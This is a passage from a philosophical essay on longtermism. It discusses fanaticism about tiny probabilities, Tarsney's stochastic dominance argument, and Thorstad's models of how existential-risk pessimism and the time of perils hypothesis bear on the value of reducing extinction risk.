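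If a chance of 1 in 100 million is too small for her but 1 in 100,000 is large enough for a society, then, puzzlingly, a thousand donors like her would each be right to refuse even though together they ought to give. Greaves and MacAskill are inclined to trust our intuitions about society and distrust those about very small probabilities. They tentatively conclude that the objection fails.

### What it costs to reject fanaticism

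They also appeal to an argument by Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas, published as a working paper in 2020 and in a journal in 2024. *Tiny probabilities of great value*, an essay on utilitarianism.net, presents it as a series of trades. You have one year of happy life left. Someone offers you ten years with probability 0.999, and immediate death otherwise, and you accept. He then offers a hundred years with probability 0.999², which is only 0.1% lower, and you accept again. After n trades you have a 0.999ⁿ chance of living 10ⁿ years. Ten trades give you an excellent prospect, a 99% chance of ten billion years, but after 50,000 trades your chance of surviving is below one in 10²¹.

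Each trade looks like an improvement. If each one is, and if "better than" is transitive (A is better than C whenever A is better than B and B is better than C), the final gamble is better than the year you started with, which is the fanatical conclusion. To avoid it, we must either reject transitivity or hold that at some point no increase in the prize, however large, makes up for a slightly lower chance of winning it. Beckstead and Thomas call the second view timid.

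Timidity leads to extreme caution in some choices, and it makes events beyond our influence relevant to what we should do. If extra good counts for less and less as the total in the universe approaches some limit, a donor would need to know how much good the universe already contains, perhaps on distant planets or in ancient civilizations, before deciding where to give. Beckstead and Thomas present their result as a paradox because all three ways to resolve it are unattractive.

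Hayden Wilkinson, in *In defence of fanaticism* (2022), draws the stronger conclusion that we should accept fanaticism. He begins with a donor who can either save a life or fund speculative research that has a tiny chance of leading to an immense number of blissful lives. Choosing the research seems absurd, but he thinks the alternatives to fanaticism are worse. He argues that anti-fanatics, besides facing the difficulties above, must either judge structurally identical choices differently when the stakes change or let absurdly small differences in probability decide them. They may also have to make choices that they know they would reject if they learned more.

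His argument is comparative, so its force depends on how bad fanaticism is. A fanatic can face gambles like the St. Petersburg game, in which a coin is tossed until it lands heads and the prize doubles with every toss. The expected prize is infinite, although every prize the game can pay is finite. Someone who maximizes the expected prize therefore prefers the game to any prize she could win from it, and would want to trade back her winnings for another turn. Jacob Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* treats the pursuit of tiny chances over sure things as a counterexample to expected value theory and argues for a moderate theory instead.

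### Rounding down to zero

A more direct remedy is to treat sufficiently small probabilities as zero. The idea goes back at least to d'Alembert and Buffon in the eighteenth century, and the philosopher Bradley Monton revived it in 2019. Monton objects that someone who maximizes expected utility in gambles like the St. Petersburg game will almost certainly end up poor from pursuing prizes she never wins.

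Defenders of expected value sometimes reply that maximising it gives the best results in the long run. Tarsney (2018), in *Exceeding Expectations*, reports a general consensus that this defence fails because nobody makes infinitely many independent choices. If each $1 million gift had a 10⁻⁸ chance of making a difference, a donor would need to make a hundred million such gifts to expect one success.

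Choosing a cutoff is hard. Buffon suggested 1 in 10,000, which would rule out the individual's gift, the $1 billion programme and most reasons for wearing a seat belt. A cutoff of one in a trillion would keep the gift if p is 10⁻⁸ and discard it if p is 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. Applying a cutoff also requires deciding what counts as one outcome. If we describe the future in enough detail, every possibility has a negligible probability, and a rule that ignored them all would leave no outcomes on which to base a decision. Tarsney's measure of how Pascalian a choice is avoids this problem by removing the best and worst outcomes up to a given total probability.

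Tarsney raises a more general difficulty in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes* (2026). Suppose an anti-fanatic considers a probability of one in a million too small to matter. She faces a million equally likely outcomes and can replace one of them with something astronomically better, but all the others would become very slightly worse. She declines, however good the replacement is. If she had the altered prospect anyway and got the same offer for another of the original outcomes, she would again prefer to decline. But after a million replacements, she would be certain of something far better than anything she started with. She prefers each prospect to the next in the series but prefers the last to the first, so her preferences form a cycle. The thousand donors are in a similar position, except that no single donor makes all the choices.

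In *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future* (2023), Petra Kosonen argues that rounding small probabilities down to zero would not undermine longtermism. If we ignore vast but improbable futures, the remaining future may still be large enough to support it, and the risk of extinction is not negligible on most estimates. The more serious problem is that one person's chance of preventing extinction may fall below the cutoff. Kosonen suggests that people should therefore consider what they can achieve together. Greaves and MacAskill's figures fit the first two points, since AI safety does more good than bednets even in the smallest future they consider. It is harder to settle whether a donor should think of herself as part of a group, particularly if her choice won't affect whether the others give.

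### Tarsney's middle position

Tarsney rejects both extremes. He argues in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes* that rationality permits a range of attitudes to long shots, from fairly fanatical to fairly anti-fanatical. But he thinks even an anti-fanatic must often take the long shot, for a reason he develops in *Exceeding Expectations*.

One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some level. Choosing a dominated option means giving up a better chance of a good result for nothing in return, so even people who dislike risk can accept a rule against it. On its own, the rule rarely settles whether to take a long shot. Saving one life for certain is not dominated by a 1% chance of saving 200, because the certain option is more likely to save at least one.

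The comparison changes when we consider the total value of the world, most of which the donor can't affect and knows little about. Call this background value B. Let the safe option add s to it, and let the long shot add G with probability q, whatever B is. The safe option raises the total to some level x or above if B falls short of x by s or less. The long shot does so if B falls short by G or less and the gamble pays off. The long shot is therefore at least as likely to reach every level if, for every x,

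q × P(x − G ≤ B < x) ≥ P(x − s ≤ B < x).

With s = 1, G = 200 and q = 0.01, the range on the left is 200 times as wide as the range on the right. If the donor is so uncertain about B that its probability is spread almost evenly over ranges of this size, B is about 200 times as likely to fall in the left-hand range as in the right-hand one. One percent of 200 is 2, which is more than 1, so the long shot dominates. This is the same comparison as in an expected value calculation, but it requires no assumption about how much risk to tolerate.

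The extremes of B must not be too improbable. An ordinary bell curve won't work however wide it is, because its tails thin out too quickly. A Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and fatter tails, works in this example once its scale (the average distance from the middle) reaches about 125 lives.

A tiny probability is different because the left-hand side of the formula can never exceed q, however large the prize. If the safe option raises the chance of reaching some level by more than q, the long shot doesn't dominate, and an anti-fanatic may refuse it. With a Laplace distribution, the scale must be at least about s/q for the long shot to dominate. Tarsney's donor gives up 1 V for her long shot, so if q is 10⁻⁸, the scale must be at least 10⁸ V, or about 170 years of everything Earth now produces. Someone who doesn't know whether other planets are inhabited could easily be that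 uncertain. If q is 2 × 10⁻²⁶, as in Tarsney's scenario with low r and Dyson spheres, the scale must be at least 5 × 10²⁵ V, or as much as six billion Earths would produce over the present age of the universe.

The theory makes the donor's duty depend on her uncertainty about things she can't change, which Wilkinson counts against anti-fanaticism. Tarsney grants that this seems implausible at first but defends it. A critic could accept the mathematics but argue that the donor should evaluate the difference she makes, rather than the total value of a universe that is mostly out of her reach. On that view, her uncertainty about the rest of the universe no longer matters, and an anti-fanatic may again refuse the long shot. Tarsney concluded in 2026 that, for those who do care about the total, permissive and anti-fanatical theories will often, but not always, agree with expected value in practice.

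## Thorstad's argument that high extinction risk lowers the value of preventing it

A donor willing to act on small probabilities might still find that there is less future to save than she thought. David Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, grants longtermists expected value theory and total utilitarianism, so his argument doesn't depend on the dispute over fanaticism. He starts from many longtermists' belief that humanity is in great danger now. Ord puts the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six, and the median estimate at a 2008 conference in Oxford was a 19% chance of human extinction by then. Thorstad calls this view existential risk pessimism and uses a risk of 20% per century as his example.

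Thorstad argues that pessimism about extinction risk often weakens the case for reducing it, even though we usually do more about likely dangers than unlikely ones. If the danger continues, preventing one catastrophe gains only the time until the next. He is arguing against the "astronomical value thesis", the claim that the best available ways to reduce existential risk have astronomically high value.

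### The simple model

Thorstad takes his first model from Ord. Every century of human existence has the same value v, the risk of extinction is the same in every century, and nothing after extinction has any value. Write R for this per-century risk, to keep it apart from Tarsney's yearly rate r. Humanity survives this century with probability 1 − R, this century and the next with probability (1 − R)², and so on, so the expected value of the future is

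v × [(1 − R) + (1 − R)² + …] = v(1 − R)/R.

At a risk of 20%, the future is worth only four centuries of human life. At 0.1%, it is worth almost a thousand.

Now suppose that a project removes a fraction f of this century's risk and leaves later centuries as dangerous as before. It raises the chance of surviving the century by f × R. Survival is worth v/R, which is this century's v plus the v(1 − R)/R that we can expect afterwards. The project is therefore worth

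fR × v/R = fv.

The level of risk does not affect the value of cutting it by a given fraction. When the risk is higher, the same fractional cut is more likely to prevent extinction, but the future it gains is proportionately shorter. Halving this century's risk is worth half a century whether the risk falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%, and eliminating it is worth one century.

Comparing risk cuts of the same absolute size makes things worse for the pessimist. She might ask for this comparison because halving a large risk is harder than halving a small one. But an absolute cut of p is worth p × v/R, so a cut of one percentage point is worth a twentieth of a century when the risk is 20% and half a century when it is 2%. Tarsney's steady state result has the same form, with p multiplied by the yearly value of civilization and divided by r.

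Lasting protection helps less than one might expect. If extinction risk starts at 20% per century, a project that cut it by 10% in every future century would be worth only five-ninths of a century of human existence. A permanent 90% cut would be worth 45 centuries.

But even a fraction of a century's value is large. Earth produces about 60 million V per century on Tarsney's figures, so removing 10% of this century's risk is worth 6 million V, as much as $6 trillion of public health spending at his rate. Thorstad accepts that reducing existential risk could be quite valuable, and that the benefits to people alive today might be enough to justify some projects. Friedman and colleagues suggest multiplying seven billion people by the 40 years each has left to live, which gives 280 billion years of life (they write 28 billion by mistake). With Todd's p of 10⁻⁷, a $1 million gift would be worth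 2.8 V even if we ignored everyone born later. Thorstad's argument therefore counts against the claim that the far future makes such projects vastly better than everything else, but not against the claim that they are worth funding.

### When value grows

Future centuries may be worth more than ours because they will have more people or better lives. Thorstad therefore also considers futures in which the Nth century from now is worth N, N² or N³ times as much as the present one. The table gives the value of a 10% relative cut in this century's risk, as a multiple of the present century's value.

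| Growth in value | R = 20% | R = 2% | R = 0.2% | R = 0.02% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Linear | 0.5 | 5 | 50 | 500 |
| Quadratic | 4.5 | 495 | 49,950 | 5 million |
| Cubic | 60.5 | 73,505 | 75 million | 75 billion |

Growth always raises the value of the project, but by far more when the risk is low. Under cubic growth the 10% cut is worth fv(6 − 6R + R²)/R³, so a thousandfold fall in R makes it about a billion times more valuable. The value of an absolute cut has R⁴ in the denominator, as in Tarsney's model.

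In an appendix, Thorstad gives three reasons for caution about Tarsney's model of cubic growth. Demographers expect the human population to shrink eventually, and more resources no longer reliably lead to more people. Cubic growth also requires settlers to keep expanding in every direction for many centuries, which only a civilization strongly committed to expansion would do. Finally, if extinction risk is high, expansion must begin soon to add much expected value. At a risk of 20% per century, humanity has only an 11% chance of surviving the 1,000 years before Tarsney's settlers set out.

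Thorstad's cubic row gives much higher values than Tarsney's model. In that row, value starts to grow at once and reaches 1,000 times its present level in the tenth century of the calculation. After 1,000 years of settlement, Tarsney's civilization produces less than six times as much as Earth does now, and in the long run it produces about 1/200 of what Thorstad's formula implies.

### Twenty percent per century in Tarsney's terms

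A constant yearly rate r implies a risk of 1 − e⁻¹⁰⁰ʳ per century, so a 20% risk per century corresponds to an r of about 0.0022. The break-even rate in Tarsney's cubic growth model is 0.000135, or about 1.3% per century, which is less than a sixteenth of that. With r at 0.0022 and Tarsney's p of 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, the gift is worth about 0.00002 V.

With a more favourable p, the gift can beat public health even at this level of risk, though not because of the very distant future. Suppose that $1 million lowers this century's risk by 10⁻⁸, as Greaves and MacAskill's figures for AI imply, that the risk stays at 20% per century, and that humanity never leaves Earth. If civilization survives this century, it can expect to last about 450 more years. At 600,000 V per year, this makes the gift worth about 2.7 V. Only about 0.4 V of that comes from the time after the first 1,000 years, because humanity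 has only a 13% chance of surviving the other nine centuries. The donor should still prefer the gift, but what Tarsney calls the far future accounts for little of its value. (Greaves and MacAskill, who start the far future at 100 years, would count all of it.)

This doesn't refute Tarsney, because his r applies only to the period starting 1,000 years from now. A donor can consistently put this century's risk at 20% and r at 10⁻⁵ if she expects the danger to fall before then.

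### The time of perils

Thorstad considers such a fall the pessimist's best way to defend the astronomical value thesis. According to the time of perils hypothesis, which he traces to the astronomer Carl Sagan, existential risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level if we survive. In Thorstad's model, the risk is R for N centuries and much lower from then on. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is worth

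fv[1 − (1 − R)ᴺ] + fR(1 − R)ᴺ⁻¹ × V(safe).

The first term is the benefit during the perilous period, which is always less than fv. Any astronomical value is in the second term, which is the probability that the project prevents extinction this century (fR) times the probability of surviving the remaining perilous centuries times V(safe), the value of the future after that.

If the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and 0.1% per century afterwards, a 10% cut is worth 16 centuries. (Thorstad writes 160, but his table and formula give 16.) The cut is worth 2.8 centuries if the period of high risk lasts ten centuries, and 0.1 if it lasts fifty, the same as in the simple model. Thorstad compares this to a person with a 20% chance of dying each day. She should put a lot of effort into surviving if the danger lasts only a weekend, but if it lasts a year, she will almost certainly die anyway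 and would do better to enjoy the time she has.

The risk after the perilous period also has to be very low. If it is 1% per century, the cut in risk is worth only 1.6 centuries, even if the perilous period lasts just two centuries. Pessimists blame today's danger on new technology, and future technology will be even more powerful, so they need a reason to expect risk to fall so steeply. Thorstad examines three possible reasons.

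Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser. Ord thinks that civilization as a whole could acquire virtues such as patience and unity, but Thorstad finds few details about how this would happen or how much it would reduce the risk. A unified world would have about twenty times as many people to protect as a country with 5% of the world's population, so it would have at most twenty times as much reason to act. Thorstad considers this orders of magnitude too little. He also expects voters to reject a government that is much more patient than they are.

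The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner offers a more precise argument. As people become richer, they value additional consumption less and survival more. In his 2020 growth model, a society that allocates its resources optimally therefore moves labour and research into safety, and under some conditions the risk falls exponentially towards zero. Thorstad calls this one of the best arguments for the hypothesis, but he notes that the model treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas pessimists mainly fear technology. Safety research can also create risks, since a device that deflects asteroids away from Earth could also deflect them towards it. And real societies don't allocate resources optimally, because each country would prefer to leave the cost of protecting humanity to the others.

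Like Tarsney, Thorstad thinks that settling space would protect us mainly from natural disasters. Ord puts the total risk this century at 1 in 6, and all natural risks together at only 1 in 10,000. Thorstad doubts that a few colonists on Mars would stop a hostile superintelligence that had already taken over Earth. Colonies many light years apart might have years of warning, but humanity won't have such colonies for millennia, which is too late to make the perilous period short.

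Thorstad sets aside a fourth possibility, that advanced AI will end the danger, because it raises too many questions for one paper. Some readers of an online version thought this left out the most important case. An AI that could kill humans on several planets could also, if it shared our aims, protect us from most other threats. Thorstad replied that if this is right, much of the support for the astronomical value thesis may come from beliefs about AI. Ord attributes more than half of his one-in-six risk estimate to AI, so a case against the time of perils that leaves AI out is incomplete.

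### How far and how fast the risk must fall

In *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, written for the research organization Rethink Priorities, Arvo Muñoz Morán (2023) extends these models. He calculates year by year instead of century by century, lets the risk follow any path over time, and lets a project's effect on the risk last for any length of time. He also considers "great filters", which are repeated perilous periods with safer times between them. The table gives his results, in years of the present world's value, for a project that removes one ten-thousandth of the risk for five years. The constant-risk case uses Thorstad's 20% per century.

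| Path of risk | No growth | Cubic growth | Fast growth to a ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.0005 | 0.34 | 180 |
| Gradual decline | 0.0005 | 0.56 | 203 |
| One perilous period | 0.0089 | 54,600 | 8,620 |
| Two perilous periods | 0.0073 | 44,100 | 6,990 |

The gradual decline in risk hardly raises the project's value, because the risk stays high for too long. A second perilous period lowers the value by only about a fifth, so the value doesn't depend much on the time of perils being humanity's last. Cubic growth makes the project about six million times more valuable if there is one perilous period (the report's text gives 11 million), but only several hundred times more valuable if the risk stays constant.

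The last column suggests another way a pessimist could assign the project a higher value. If value grows very quickly and then levels off at a high ceiling, the project is worth about 360,000 times as much as without growth, even if the risk never falls. Thorstad rejects endless exponential growth as implausible, calculating that 2.1% annual growth would raise income per person above $10¹⁰⁰ within 110 centuries. That objection doesn't apply to growth that stops, but the result depends on how high the ceiling is and how soon we reach it. Muñoz Morán warns that very little data supports any of these scenarios, and he doubts that the effects of most projects last more than 50 years.

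His colleague David Bernard (2023) examines the time of perils hypothesis in *Charting the precipice*. *Rethink's CURVE Sequence*, a review of the two reports and related work, counts 18 premises that the hypothesis may need and calls it "pretty unlikely" that they all hold.

### Averaging over possible futures

Each column of Thorstad's growth table assumes one level of risk, but someone who is unsure of the level should average over them, as Tarsney does. Suppose a donor has 99% credence in a constant risk of 20% and 1% credence in a constant risk of 0.02%, with cubic growth in both cases. The first possibility contributes about 60 centuries to the value of a 10% cut in risk, while the second contributes 750 million centuries. She is still a pessimist, since her average estimate of this century's risk is 19.8%. Richard Yetter Chappell (2025) defends the general principle in *Rule High Stakes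 In, Not Out*, arguing that if a model with extremely high stakes deserves even 1% credence, the stakes are high in expectation, whatever the other models imply.

A donor who is confident that this century's risk is 20% can't use the 0.02% column, because it assumes that the risk is low now as well as later. She needs some credence that the risk will fall in the future. With no growth in value, a 1% credence in two centuries of peril followed by a 0.1% risk per century adds only 0.16 centuries to the value of a 10% cut in this century's risk. But with Thorstad's cubic growth, the cut is worth roughly 10¹¹ centuries if that scenario is true. A 1% credence then adds about a billion centuries, and her credence would have to be below about 10⁻¹¹ for the scenario to add less than one century. If space settlement proceeds at Tarsney's slower pace, that threshold is a few in a billion.

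In *Extinction risk and longtermism*, Matthew Rendall (2024) thinks a 5 or 10% credence in lasting safety is reasonable. Some dangers, such as nuclear war, recur for as long as the weapons exist, but others may threaten us only during a transition. If we survive the arrival of superintelligent AI, that risk may not come back, and if such AI is impossible, there was never any such risk. A benevolent superintelligence might also remove the other risks. Rendall concludes that longtermists don't need to appeal to tiny probabilities. In a comment on Rendall's post, Chappell called Tarsney's paper "so much better" than the critics' work because it takes uncertainty about r into account.

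When another reader asked why Rendall had chosen 5% rather than 0.5% or 50%, he said it was his subjective judgement, though he felt fairly confident that 0.5% was too low. The exact figure hardly matters if value grows cubically, since even 0.5% would leave an enormous expected value. The figure is also only one of the small probabilities in the argument. A donor still has to accept a tiny chance that her own gift prevents extinction.

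Thorstad replied to Chappell in December 2025, in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*. He objects to assigning a substantial probability to a strong claim about the future without new evidence for it. He points out that anyone can invent high-stakes possibilities, such as a "time of carols" in which everyone is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas songs forever. Most such claims must have very low probabilities because they exclude one another. The version of the time of perils hypothesis behind the largest estimates combines several claims: that the risk is now 10 to 20% per century, that it will fall within a few centuries, that the drop will be four or five orders of magnitude, and that the risk will stay low for a million years or more. Thorstad doesn't think it obvious that this combination deserves a probability near 1%, or even near 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻¹⁵.

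Thorstad adds that longtermists can't keep appealing to low credences. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025) argues in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* that a small chance of an immense future population still makes reducing the risk far better than the alternatives. But longtermists also appeal to low credences when they discuss population growth, fanaticism and rival moral theories. Thorstad argues that each appeal lowers the probability by orders of magnitude, and that the combined probability may be too small for an anti-fanatic to act on.

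Chappell replied in the comments that he had been explaining how expected value works, not defending a particular probability. His post had made an exception for cases where an equally credible possibility cancels out the high stakes, and he doesn't find the time of carols remotely as credible as the time of perils. Other commenters added that people generally want humanity to survive and will work towards it, while nobody is trying to bring about a time of carols.

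Chappell is right about the original paper. Thorstad's 2022 working paper, *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, calls the hypothesis "probably false", and the published version calls the arguments for it inconclusive. Both descriptions could fit a claim that deserves 10% credence. To show that the hypothesis hardly affects expected value, Thorstad needs the much stronger claim in his reply. The difference between the two figures he gives there, 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻¹⁵, matters a great deal. In the two-century scenario with his cubic growth, a credence of 10⁻⁵ adds about a million centuries to the value of a 10% cut in risk, while 10⁻¹⁵ adds a ten-thousandth of a century. Tarsney calls for a credence of at least one in a million in a similar combination, space settlement with an r of 10⁻⁶ or less, given that humanity survives the next 1,000 years.
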